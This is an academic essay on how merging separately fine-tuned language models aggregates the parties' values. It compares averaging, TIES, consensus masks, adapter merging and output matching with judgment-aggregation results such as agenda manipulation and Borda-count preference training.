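The dispute returns as soon as a network has a sharp nonlinearity in the wrong place. Consider a very small network with two hidden units, one for "the request is lawful" and one for "answering does more good than harm". Each party's copy sets a unit to +1 for yes and −1 for no. The network answers the request if the two values sum to more than 1.5, so both reasons must hold.

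| | Input to the lawful unit | Input to the good unit |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Party 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Party 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +1/3 | +1/3 |

What happens next depends on how a unit turns its input into a value. A switch unit gives 1 for any positive input and 0 otherwise. A linear unit rises evenly from 0 at an input of −1 to 1 at an input of +1. A rectified unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. All three kinds give 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, so each party's copy behaves identically whichever kind it uses. Party 1's copy answers with a sum of 2, and the other two refuse with a sum of 1. The merged networks differ:

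| Kind of unit | Value of each unit | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | 2 | answer |
| Linear | 2/3 | 4/3 | refuse |
| Rectified | 1/3 | 2/3 | refuse |

The same three copies produce three different collective positions, depending on the type of unit in the network. With switch units, the merged network acts as a premise-based group would. With linear units, it refuses, as it would if the organiser averaged the copies' decisions, because only one of the three copies decides to answer. If a value above one half counts as a "yes", the linear network also accepts both reasons while refusing, which matches the inconsistent majority row. With rectified units, the network rejects both reasons and refuses, which matches the consistent but very demanding rule that a "yes" needs every party.

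The merged network's decision can change without an extreme kind of unit. Suppose a unit's value rises in a straight line, passes through one half at an input of 0, and levels off at 0 and 1. The merged network switches from refusing to answering when the slope of that line exceeds 1.5 times the linear unit's. Testing the copies on this request would not reveal the slope, because their inputs are all at the extremes.

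Zhou and colleagues' first measure would not reveal it either. In all three merged networks, the two hidden values are equal, as are the averages of the copies' values (2/3 and 2/3), so the cosine similarity between the merged values and the averages is 1. The length ratio differs, at 1.5 for switch units, 1 for linear units and 0.5 for rectified units. For conflicts near a threshold, the length of the features may matter more than their direction.

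A second set of parties shows that the linear network is not really a conclusion-based group. If two parties accept both reasons and a third rejects both, the average inputs are again +1/3 and +1/3, so the merged network is the same as before. Majorities now accept lawfulness, benefit and answering, so both procedures lead to an answer, but the linear network refuses. It averages the copies' sums (2, 2 and 0) to get 4/3, which is below the threshold of 1.5, whereas a vote counts two decisions against one. In the linear regime, combining features gives the same result as combining scores, but not always the same result as counting the copies' decisions.

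Merging can overturn a unanimous decision, as the premise-based procedure did with List and Pettit's three workers and their safety device. Suppose that three parties all refuse a request, one because it is illegal, one because it is dangerous and one because it invades someone's privacy. If the network has one unit for each objection and refuses when the units sum to more than 0.5, each party's copy has a sum of 1 and refuses. In the merged network, the average input to each unit is −1/3. Switch and rectified units both turn this into 0, so the merged network complies. With linear units, each merged value is 1/3, so the sum is 1 and the network refuses. Language models mostly use smoother versions of the rectified unit, but they have far more than three units, and an objection may depend on many of them.

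### Voting on each parameter

Unlike plain averaging, several merging methods include a vote. The best known is TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues designed to stop the updates from cancelling each other (*TIES-Merging*, 2023). It first keeps only the largest changes in each party's update, typically the top 20 per cent, and sets the rest to zero. It then elects a direction for each parameter, up or down, according to which side's changes have the larger total size. Finally, it averages only the changes in the winning direction and scales the result.

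TIES chooses the sign of each parameter's merged change by the total size of the changes in each direction, not by the number of copies. With two copies, as McClendon points out, it averages the changes that agree and otherwise keeps the larger one. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) mentions counting the copies as another option.

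Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, introduced a different kind of vote, the consensus mask. It keeps a change to a parameter only if that parameter matters to at least k parties, and otherwise returns it to its value in the base model. A party counts towards k if

$$|\tau_i| \;\ge\; c\,\Big|\sum_{j\ne i}\tau_j\Big|$$

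Its own change must be at least c times as large as the combined change of all the others. Wang and colleagues choose a separate c for each task by testing.

For example, suppose party 1 changes a parameter by +0.09, party 2 by −0.02 and party 3 by −0.03, and all three changes survive trimming. With no further scaling and c = 1, the rules give:

| Rule | Merged change | Parties whose changes enter it |
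|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | +0.013 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Head count, then average of the winners | −0.025 | 2 and 3 |
| TIES | +0.09 | 1 |
| Consensus mask with k = 2 | 0 | none |

Only party 1 passes the mask's test, because its 0.09 exceeds the others' combined 0.05. Party 2's 0.02 is less than the others' combined 0.06, and party 3's 0.03 is less than the others' combined 0.07.

Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, define a quota rule as one that accepts a proposition when at least a fixed number of members accept it. Majority rule is the case where that number is just over half. Choosing the direction shared by most parties' changes would be majority rule, but TIES does not do this, because one large change can outweigh two small ones. TIES always moves a parameter in the same direction as the average of the trimmed updates would, but it leaves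 changes in the opposite direction out of the merged value. A small shift in one party's update can therefore cause a large shift in the result. If party 3's change in the example goes from −0.06 to −0.08, the merged change drops from +0.09 to −0.05, while the plain average moves only from about +0.003 to −0.003.

The consensus mask looks more like a quota rule, with k as the quota, but it does not count acceptances. If all three parties change a parameter by +0.05, each party's 0.05 is compared with c times the others' combined 0.10. With c = 1 none passes, and the mask deletes a change that everyone made. To avoid this, c must be at most one half with three parties and at most one seventh with eight. The test also ignores direction. With changes of +0.06, −0.05 and 0 and c = 0.5, parties 1 and 2 both pass, and the mask keeps the combined change of +0.01 although party 2's change was negative.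 Im and colleagues describe the models as agreeing "to accept" a change, but the test measures whether a parameter is important to a party, not whether the party approves of the change.

Wang and colleagues call a parameter selfish if it matters to only one task, and with k = 2 the mask removes all changes to such parameters. This often helps when combining skills. On 20 image tasks, adding the mask to a merge that simply sums the updates raised average accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The drawback when combining values is that the mask may delete a safeguard that only one party cares about.

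Im and colleagues compared these methods on copies tuned for instruction-following, mathematics, multilingual use and safety. With a single merge of Llama-3.1-8B, the normalised scores were:

| Method | Instructions | Mathematics | Multilingual | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition of updates | 0.390 | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.919 | 0.704 |
| TIES | 0.390 | 1.017 | 1.002 | 0.698 | 0.852 |
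| Addition with consensus mask | 0.293 | 0.458 | 0.812 | 0.977 | 0.694 |

A party that cared about mathematics would choose TIES, but one that cared about safety would choose the mask, which did at least as well as TIES on safety with all four base models. The feared loss of safeguards under the mask therefore did not occur here. Each rule had the better average on two of the models.

### Can a parameter stand for a proposition?

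Calling these methods voting rules is misleading because it suggests that the parties hold an opinion on each parameter. In judgment aggregation, a proposition has a negation and logical links to other propositions, which the members understand. "This parameter should go up" has neither in any useful sense, since the effect of an increase depends on the other parameters and on how the network is parameterized. *SimMerge* (2026) states the two-model version of TIES for the parameters themselves instead of the updates. Under that version, if one party raises a parameter from 0.50 to 0.59 and another lowers it to 0.48, they do not disagree, because both values are positive.

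The experiments also count against treating the direction of a parameter change as an opinion. Yadav and colleagues found opposite changes even between models tuned on the same task, with the same aim. McClendon's two copies learned the same kind of work, yet only 51.9 per cent of the parameters changed in both had moved in the same direction, about what chance would give. For the roughly half that moved in opposite directions, TIES keeps the larger change. This made no detectable difference in that experiment. On 168 test tasks, the TIES merge completed 14.3 per cent, a merge by another method 15.5 per cent and a jointly trained model 16.1 per cent, differences that chance could easily produce. The study covers one pair of models, each trained once.

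Wang and colleagues removed parameter-level conflict by dividing a network's parameters at random into eight equal groups and tuning a different group for each of eight tasks. The merged model still kept only 76.6 per cent of the separate models' accuracy, compared with 77.0 per cent when the models were tuned in the ordinary way before merging. Wang and colleagues explain that each task's changes alter features that the other tasks rely on. Parties that tuned separate parameters could therefore still degrade each other's results.

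Finally, the best direction for the group on a given parameter may be one that no vote on that parameter would find. On eleven language tasks, TIES scored 66.4 when it chose each parameter's direction by vote. When Yadav and colleagues took the directions from a jointly trained model instead, the score rose to 72.0, slightly above the separate models' 71.4 and close to the joint model's 73.1. Joint training sets each parameter in light of all the others, which a rule that treats parameters one at a time cannot do.

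### Pooling probabilities for the premises

If parameters cannot serve as premises, something larger might. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, Dietrich and List (2017) worked out what premise-based aggregation requires when the members have degrees of belief. Among the events to which a group must assign probabilities, they treat the basic ones as premises. The group's probability for a premise may depend only on the members' probabilities for that premise. Its probabilities for the other events only have to be coherent with those for the premises, so the group can use further information to set them.

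In the textbook case, the averages for the two reasons are both 2/3, so the probability that both are true can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3. If the group treats the reasons as independent, it gets 4/9 and leans towards refusing. If it assumes that requests are lawful exactly when they are beneficial, it gets 2/3 and leans towards answering. Linear pooling of whole opinions gives 1/3, the lowest possible value. Once the group has pooled its judgments on each reason, its decision depends on an assumption about how the reasons are correlated, which the later layers supply in a merged network.

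Dietrich and List also show how the requirement to respect unanimous certainty about every event limits the pooling of the premises themselves. Lawfulness and benefit are logically independent, so the group does not have to average them, but it must pool both in the same way. If the organiser also counts "the model should answer" as a premise, the premises become logically connected, and the group must use a weighted average with the same weights for all three.

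All of this requires someone to specify which events are basic. Dietrich and List acknowledge that no purely formal criterion can do this, since simple events can usually be defined from complicated ones as well as the other way around. They suggest counting an event as basic if a natural language expresses it in a sentence not built from others with words such as "and" and "or", though the result then depends on the language. Alternatively, the group can declare as premises whatever it wants to settle separately.

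### What could serve as a premise in a network

A network's layers don't provide a criterion for separating premises from conclusions. Each layer's features are computed from earlier layers and used by later ones, so the premises could end at any layer. Cross-task linearity doesn't single one out, because it holds in all of them.

An organiser can still follow Dietrich and List's last suggestion and name the premises in advance, for instance lawfulness and harm, then look for a pattern of features in some layer that tracks each one. To support the premise-based reading, each pattern would have to mean the same thing in every copy, which is plausible for copies that stay close to one base model. Its value in the merged model would have to depend only on its values in the copies. Changing it would also have to change the merged model's decision in the expected way, since a pattern that merely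 accompanies a decision is not a reason for it. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with averaged features comes nearest to testing this last condition, but it changed a whole layer's features at once and tested skills rather than reasons.

In that experiment, the later layers also came from the base model. In an actual merge, the organiser averages those layers too, which contain the rule that connects the reasons to the conclusion. Tuning may well have changed that rule instead of the reasons. For example, a party that rewards refusals can get them either by teaching its copy that the request is harmful or by making the copy harder to persuade, whatever the reasons.

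The small network with switch units shows why this matters. Suppose that all three copies accept both reasons on the textbook request, but that parties 2 and 3 have raised the sum required for an answer from 1.5 to 2.5. Copy 1 still answers, and copies 2 and 3 still refuse. After averaging, both units have the value 1 and the required sum is about 2.17, so the merged network refuses, whereas it answered when the parties disagreed about the reasons. The organiser cannot tell which case applies from the copies' replies to the textbook request. Replies to requests on which only one of the reasons is in doubt might distinguish the two cases, if the parties tuned on any such requests.

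## The view that a merged model has no determinate collective values

The premise-based and conclusion-based readings differ on how a merge combines the parties' views, but both require that those views determine a collective position. A sceptic denies that they do, arguing that the same parties with the same values could produce many different merged models, depending on the organiser's choices. On this view, the merged model behaves in a definite way, but its behaviour doesn't express a position that the parties hold together.

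The best support for this view comes from research on agenda manipulation, in which someone changes a group's decision by changing the questions it votes on.

### How a chair can reverse a board's view

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose board decides by majority vote whether prices will rise. The chair wants the board to conclude that they will, but knows that most members disagree. The chair drops that question and instead asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation.

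| Question | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the economy grow? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Does growth imply inflation? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Will prices rise? (dropped by the chair) | yes | no | no | no |

The board answers yes to both new questions, which together imply that prices will rise. No member has changed their mind or voted insincerely.

The chair took a risk, because a "no" on growth would have left inflation undecided. An earlier paper, Dietrich's *Judgment aggregation* (2006), avoids that risk in an example about a cabinet's budget. Applied to the bank, its approach changes the last question to whether prices will rise if and only if the economy grows. Member 1 says yes, and so does member 2, who expects neither. Member 3 says no. The board again predicts inflation, but now any pair of answers would have settled whether it did.

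Dietrich defines an agenda's scope as all the propositions that any complete and consistent set of answers to it would settle. Two agendas are equivalent if they have the same scope. "Will the economy grow?" and "Will prices rise?" form an agenda equivalent to the chair's improved pair of questions. The two agendas describe the same decision in different terms, but majority voting on them gives opposite answers about inflation.

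The textbook case is even more sensitive to wording. Its three propositions depend on two facts: whether the request is lawful and whether answering does more good than harm. An organiser could ask about both directly, or ask about one and then ask whether both questions have the same answer.

| Questions put to the three parties | Majority | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful? More good than harm? | yes, yes | Both reasons hold, so answer |
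| Lawful? Same answer for both reasons? | yes, no | Lawful but harmful, so refuse |
| More good than harm? Same answer for both reasons? | yes, no | Beneficial but unlawful, so refuse |

All three agendas are equivalent, and each produces a consistent position. The first position matches party 1's entire row of the original table, the second matches party 2's, and the third matches party 3's. Whoever words the questions can therefore choose which party wins while counting every vote equally.

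### What would prevent agenda manipulation

Dietrich distinguishes three ways in which a group's judgments could be insensitive to the agenda:

- **Basic insensitivity.** If a proposition is on two agendas, the group judges it the same way under both.
- **Full insensitivity.** The same holds for every proposition in the scope of both agendas, including those that the group's answers only imply.
- **Focal insensitivity.** The same holds for propositions in both scopes that every member accepts, whether explicitly or by implication.

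Majority voting on the three textbook agendas satisfies the basic kind because each question gets the same answer wherever it appears, but it fails the full kind because the implied decision changes from answering to refusing.

Full insensitivity is too demanding. It requires independence for everything in the scope, and Dietrich's 2006 paper implies that, on any agenda with more than one issue, this leaves only two kinds of rule, those that copy a dictator and those that give the same judgments whatever the members think.

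The weaker kinds look more achievable. Basic insensitivity requires ordinary independence. Focal insensitivity, together with the modest requirement that the group adopt any judgment set all members share, is equivalent to what Dietrich calls implicit consensus preservation. Under this condition, if every member's judgments imply some proposition in the scope, the group's judgments must imply it too. List and Pettit's three workers violate this condition, because their votes on the reasons commit the group to a sacrifice they all oppose.

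The scope always contains the proposition that one of the members' complete positions, each listed in full, is correct. Every member accepts that proposition, so the group must accept it too. The condition therefore requires the group to adopt some member's entire judgment set, though not necessarily the same member's each time.

Dietrich's 2016 theorem covers rules that accept all rational judgment sets and always return a rational judgment set. If such a rule satisfies both independence and implicit consensus preservation, it must be a dictatorship, unless the agenda is nested or tiny. A tiny agenda has at most two issues, like the pairs of questions above. In a nested agenda, each proposition implies the next, as in "prices will rise by at most 1 per cent", "by at most 2 per cent" and so on. Majority voting works on nested agendas because the result always matches the position of a median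 member. An organiser could, for example, build a nested agenda about how detailed the model's instructions may be.

The theorem covers most other agendas, including the textbook agenda with all three propositions. Earlier theorems still allowed oligarchies there. But when a "yes" needs all three parties, the group rejects both reasons even though every party thinks at least one of them holds. This violates implicit consensus preservation.

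Dietrich concludes only that nearly every proposed rule is open to agenda manipulation in some way and to some degree. To show that groups have no views, the sceptic needs a further premise, that no agenda is the right one. Logically, this is plausible for the three textbook agendas, but it is less plausible in practice, because people normally ask whether a request is lawful and whether it is harmful, not whether those two questions have the same answer.

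### One model, many sets of parameters

The theorem does not apply directly to weight averaging, which doesn't satisfy independence over answers, but averaging has a similar weakness. Different parameters can describe the same model, just as equivalent agendas describe the same decision in different terms, and the average depends on which parameters each party supplies. This comparison is an inference, not a result from either literature.

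The smallest example is the earlier model with two parameters, whose product determines the output. Party 1's copy contains 1 and 1. Party 2's copy also has a product of 1, but there are many ways to write it:

| Party 2's parameters | Party 2's product | Merged parameters | Merged product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 5.5 and 0.55 | 3.03 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
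| −10 and −0.1 | 1 | −4.5 and 0.45 | −2.03 |

The parties agree completely in every row, yet the merged product can be any number that is at least 1 or at most 0, depending on how party 2 writes its copy. Da Silva, Adnan and colleagues (2026) use a similar two-parameter model in *Generalizing the Geometry of Model Merging Through Fréchet Averages* to show that plain averaging is ambiguous. They add that TIES also depends on how a copy is written, because it uses the sizes and signs of individual parameters.

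The analogy with agendas is imperfect because a new agenda changes the questions for every member, whereas a function-preserving rewriting can change just one party's copy. Such a rewriting is more like one board member filling in the ballot in a private code that the vote counter doesn't know about.

Large models allow many such rewritings. In an attention layer, which decides how much each word should draw on the others, the network multiplies a matrix of queries W_Q by a matrix of keys W_K. For any invertible matrix M,

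$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

so a party can rewrite both matrices without affecting the result. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, list several other rewritings, such as reordering the attention heads and rotating the coordinates that all layers share.

The sign reversal that Shi and colleagues used against weight averaging is the case where M is minus the identity matrix. They tuned two copies of T5-large, one for relevance and one for factual accuracy. Averaging the copies' parameters did about as well as pooling their outputs. But when they reversed the signs of the queries and keys in the last two layers of one copy, averaging did noticeably worse than pooling. If the two copies' query and key matrices in those layers had been identical before the reversal, they would have averaged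 to exactly zero, and the layers would have given every word equal attention.

A party can also deliberately rewrite its copy to disrupt the merge. *Model Unmerging*, a 2025 paper, presents MergeLock, a method that rewrites a model so that it works as before but merges badly. Da Silva and colleagues report that the merged model's performance collapses. The organiser could not detect the rewriting by comparing the rewritten copy's answers with the original's.

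### Averaging the factors of an adapter

Ordinary tuning rarely reverses signs, but a common memory-saving method creates a similar ambiguity. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a party leaves each of the base model's matrices unchanged and learns an update BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 16, B and A together contain about 131,000 numbers, while a full update would contain 16.8 million.

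An organiser can average the parties' products or average their factors separately. The results differ:

$$\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i B_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j \lambda_j A_j\Big) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2 B_iA_i + \sum_{i\neq j}\lambda_i\lambda_j B_iA_j$$

With three parties and equal coefficients, each party's own update gets a weight of 1/9 instead of 1/3. The rest of the merged update comes from six cross terms, each combining one party's B with another party's A. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these products "chimeric" because they match no participant's training. In the smallest example, one party's factors are 1 and 1 and the other's are −1 and −1. The two own updates contribute ½ and the cross terms −½, so the merged update is zero.

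The cross terms matter more on some tasks than on others. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared a merge of whole updates with a merge of factors, scaled so that each adapter's own update had the same weight in both. On questions where the source document was available, merging whole updates scored between 0.035 lower and 0.008 higher than merging factors, so the cross terms did little harm. Ordinary averaging of the factors, which also shrinks each adapter's own update, lowered the score by 0.176 to 0.348. On eight image tasks, the cross terms alone lowered the score by about ten points. Cross terms might do more harm when the parties' values conflict than they did with these adapters, but the experiments did not test that.

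Averaging the products removes the cross terms, but the average of N updates of rank r can have a rank of up to Nr. If the result has to be an adapter of the original size, the organiser must choose what to discard. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) keeps only the r strongest directions. Suppose two parties have rank-1 updates in unrelated directions, with strengths of 3 and 2. Equal averaging gives strengths of 1.5 and 1, and keeping only the stronger direction removes party 2's update entirely. The organiser can avoid this loss by adding the full average to the base model's matrix.

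### What the organiser decides

Function-preserving rewritings are only one source of ambiguity. Even if all parties write their copies in the same way, the organiser makes at least six choices. Some loosely resemble setting the agenda, and others choosing the voting rule.

| Choice | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Agenda | It supplies the common writing and the default for anything the parties leave alone |
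| Layers merged | Agenda | Parameters outside these layers are not open to the parties' influence |
| Method | Rule | It turns several updates into one |
| Order of merging | Rule | It can change the parties' weights |
| Coefficients | Rule | They are the parties' weights |
| Selecting test | Agenda | It determines which questions count when the organiser compares candidate merges |

The choice of which layers to merge can favour one contributor over another. In *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection*, Evans, Etheridge and colleagues (2026) tuned copies of an image model on four tasks and averaged them with equal coefficients, merging the last of the model's twelve blocks, then the last four, then all twelve. As they merged more blocks, the merged model's accuracy rose from 74.2 to 86.7 to 91.5 per cent on one set of photographs, CIFAR-10, but fell from 93.3 to 89.0 to 77.9 per cent on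 another, STL-10. They tuned only the blocks they merged, so the copies also differed between the three merges, but the STL-10 copy's own accuracy stayed at about 98 per cent.

The order of merging matters even for a plain average. An organiser who averages copies 1 and 2 equally, then averages the result equally with copy 3, gives copy 3 half the weight. Adjusting the coefficients can correct this, but it can't remove the order effects in TIES. Suppose three parties change a parameter by +0.04, +0.02 and −0.035, and the organiser skips trimming and scaling. Merging parties 1 and 2 first gives +0.03. Party 3's change is larger and has the opposite sign, so TIES keeps only that change and the final result is −0.035. Merging parties 1 and 3 first gives +0.04, and adding party 2 then gives +0.03. Dietrich likewise treats the order in which a group considers propositions as part of the rule,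 and notes that others have studied manipulation of that order separately.

The test used to select the merging coefficient is the easiest choice to overlook because it doesn't change the parameters. Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, merged pairs of copies for six criteria, such as safety and correctness, and reported the best-scoring coefficient for each, which favoured merging over their own method. In a merge of values, the same procedure would let whoever wrote the test decide which values the merged model has. Suppose a permissive copy and a strict copy have equal and opposite scores for answering borderline requests, and averaging the copies averages those scores. The merged model then answers whenever the permissive copy's coefficient exceeds one half. A test full of harmless requests that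 models often refuse will favour a coefficient above one half, while a test full of dangerous requests will favour a smaller one.

An organiser who promises equal coefficients therefore restricts only part of the merging rule. The choice of base model, layers and test can still bias the result, and the parties may not think to negotiate over these choices because they look like technical details.

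A defender of merging could reply that every collective decision depends on a procedure. In the doctrinal paradox, a court's verdict depends on whether it counts votes on issues or on outcomes, and people still attribute the verdict to the court, though a court normally has an accepted procedure before it hears the case. Attributing a merged model's values to the parties is similarly justified if they agree on all six choices before they tune, but the sceptic has the better argument if the organiser makes the choices after seeing how each candidate merge behaves. The organiser can also measure how much the choices affect the model's answers by repeating the merge under several reasonable choices. Answers that stay the same depend little on the organiser's discretion, at least over the range of choices tested.

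### A shared base model

The simplest reply to the problem of rewriting is that copies of one base model stay close to that model. Crisostomi adds that straight-line paths between models are most likely to preserve performance when the models share a starting point and some early training.

The two-parameter example shows how much closeness helps. If party 1's copy contains 1 and 1 and party 2's contains c and 1/c, the merged product differs from 1 by

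$$\frac{(c-1)^2}{4c}$$

For c = 1.1 the error is only 0.002, so small accidental differences in writing have very small effects. The large errors in the table require rewritings that tuning is unlikely to produce by chance.

This reply largely answers the worry about accidents when parties tune the whole model, but it is weaker for adapters. Training usually starts with one factor (B) at zero and the other (A) at random values, so parties that draw different random values have no common basis for their factors. They can restore one by agreeing to keep a single A fixed and tune only B, since averaging the factors then also averages the products. Even averaging whole updates may not be enough. Da Silva and colleagues report that merging methods that work well on fully tuned copies can do much worse on adapters, even when all the adapters share a base model.

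Starting every copy from the same parameters does not necessarily make the merge neutral. If a model's behavior depends only on the product of two parameters, a base model with parameters 1 and 1 behaves exactly like one with 2 and 0.5. But a small gradient step at the same learning rate changes the second model's product more than twice as much. If the developer had published the base model with different but equivalent parameters, the parties' tuning could have produced different copies and a different merge. Sharing a base turns an accidental choice of parameters into a common convention, much as a fixed agenda does for a committee.

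### Aligning the copies first

When the copies' weights are written in different ways, the organiser can look for rewritings that bring them into line before averaging. Li and Shen tried this on models trained separately from different starting points. They measured the barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two models minus the average loss of the two. For two versions of Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, alignment reduced the barrier from 4.60 to 0.23. Alignment also worked well for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters, but it left a much higher barrier for OLMo-7B, another open model, so size alone doesn't determine whether alignment succeeds.

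Their experiments also show that the search for an alignment can depend on how the initial alignment is expressed. When they adjusted only one of the two models, expressing the same initial alignment in two ways led to final barriers of 0.27 and 0.41 for a small Pythia model. The difference shrank to 0.03 when they adjusted both models. A low barrier only means that the merged model predicts ordinary text well. Two alignments could produce merged models that do this equally well but answer the textbook request differently.

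da Silva and colleagues propose removing the ambiguity by definition. Their merged model μ minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the parties' models x_i:

$$\mu^* \in \arg\min_{\mu}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\, d(\mu, x_i)^2$$

They measure the distance d between two models after choosing the rewriting that brings them closest, so the result does not depend on how any party wrote its copy. On eight image tasks with adapters, their method retained 77.1 per cent of the separate copies' accuracy on average, compared with 63.8 per cent for simply adding the updates and 76.4 per cent for the best competing method. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) takes a similar approach to attention layers, merging the products that rewriting leaves unchanged and then splitting the merged product back into separate matrices.

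Both methods would resolve the objection from the smallest example, in which averaging loses the parties' agreement. When the parties disagree, the organiser still has to choose a distance. Da Silva and colleagues call this the key design choice and mention that one could minimise plain distances instead of squared ones, which gives a kind of median. A median and a mean can treat an outlying party very differently, so invariance to rewriting reduces the organiser's discretion but doesn't eliminate it.

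### Defining the merge by its outputs

The last reply is to stop treating the average of the parameters as the goal. Evans and colleagues instead define a good merge as one whose outputs match given targets on a set of calibration inputs. Their method, output-space projection, scales each row of each party's update separately and looks for the scales d that minimise the total mismatch:

$$\min_{d}\sum_j \ell\big(f(x_j;\theta_0+\delta(d)),\,y_j\big)$$

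Here x_j is a calibration input, y_j is the target output, usually from one of the tuned copies, δ(d) is the combined update, and ℓ measures the mismatch. If the organiser merges one layer, uses squared error and approximates the later layers by a linear function, the problem is convex, so standard methods find the best solution. With several layers, Evans and colleagues did better by adjusting all the scales together with gradient descent, although this doesn't guarantee the best solution.

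On eight public adapters for the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct, output-space projection reached an average accuracy of 92.4 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent for plain averaging and 94.7 per cent for the separate adapters.

This reply answers more of the objection than the others because it judges the merged model by its behaviour. But the method still builds that model from the parties' updates, so the parties' copies must share a parameterisation. If one copy is parameterised differently, the search may reduce that copy's scales to avoid damage, and the party loses influence. The organiser also chooses the calibration inputs, the layers and the measure of mismatch. In the four-block image experiment, squared error gave 95.6 per cent accuracy on a satellite-image task, against 93.5 per cent for KL divergence, so the organiser of that task would have preferred squared error. KL divergence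 was better or equal on the other three tasks.

The experiments also involved no direct conflict. Each calibration input belonged to one task and had one target, and in the image experiments each task kept its own final classification layer. The textbook request would have three targets, one from each party. If the organiser includes all three with equal weight, the measure of mismatch determines how they are combined. Squared error on the copies' scores leads to geometric pooling, which can favour a compromise reply. KL divergence from the copies' probabilities leads to linear pooling, which mostly produces one party's favourite or another's.

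The choice of mismatch measure matters much less where the copies agree. If they all give the same output on a calibration request, squared error and KL divergence are both smallest at that output, so the merged model will reproduce it as closely as the available updates allow. Factor averaging does not ensure this, as the smallest example showed. Even with squared error or KL divergence, the merge can lose agreement on requests that the organiser did not include in the calibration set.

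## The view that values should be settled before tuning, or not merged at all

Matching a merged model's outputs to targets works only where the parties agree on the targets. Some researchers would make the collective choice before tuning, by collecting people's judgments, combining them by a stated rule, and training one model on the result. Others would leave the disagreement in place and give different people different models or answers. Neither group writes about averaged parameters, so applying their arguments to merging is an inference.

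### A rule that people can inspect

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue that developers who combine feedback from many people are already making a collective choice, and should use voting theory to make it deliberately. In one proposal, several people rank the same candidate replies to a prompt, and an explicit voting rule combines their rankings into one. The developer trains a reward model on the collective ranking, then tunes the language model as usual. In another version, the developer predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate a reply and combines the predicted ratings.

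Conitzer and colleagues briefly consider treating all possible parameter settings as the options in a vote, and call this "conceptually intractable". People could rank networks by inspecting their weights, and a training method could use those rankings, but the rankings would be unnatural to give and would reveal little about anyone's values. The same objection applies to merging, which combines sets of weights that the parties have no opinions about.

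Merging coefficients tell the parties only how large a share of the parameters each of them gets. An explicit rule also shows which replies people compared, whose judgments counted, and what happens when they conflict. The parties can work through difficult cases on paper before anyone trains a model. For example, suppose they score three replies to the textbook request as follows:

| Reply | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Average | Lowest |
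|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5.0 | 2 |
| General explanation | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 0 |

Full instructions have the highest average reward. The general explanation is best for whichever party does worst. Refusal wins a majority vote, because parties 2 and 3 prefer it to both alternatives.

Each rule has a reasonable defence. The average takes account of how much party 1 wants the instructions, the lowest score protects every party from a reply it finds very bad, and the majority vote doesn't require a common scale for the parties' preferences. The scale matters here because if party 1 scored the replies 6, 3 and 0, in the same order and proportions as before, refusal would have the highest average too.

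If an organiser announces equal merging coefficients, the parties still can't tell which of these replies to expect. After one gradient step, the merged model follows the average reward, but after longer tuning it may follow none of the three rules.

### The vote hidden in ordinary preference training

A developer who states no rule for combining people's preferences still applies one. In standard preference training, people compare pairs of replies and the developer fits a single reward r to all the comparisons. The usual model assumes that a person prefers reply y to reply z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, the fitted reward ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting score that here equals the average probability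 that a reply wins against a randomly chosen alternative.

The proof, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* presents it, rests on one equation. With unlimited comparisons and a separate reward for every reply, the best fit satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

for each reply y, where P(y ≻ z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side rises with r(y), so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

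In the table above, each reply takes part in six comparisons, two for each party. Refusal wins four, the general explanation three and full instructions two. Full instructions have the highest average, but a developer who trained on these comparisons would get a reward that favours refusal, and might believe that it measured what the parties want on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, but the information is extremely valuable to a minority. Users' comparisons of replies show which one they prefer but not by how much, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grants. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, no matter how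 many it has. They do not conclude that the average is always better, since giving extra influence to people with extreme preferences can be dangerous.

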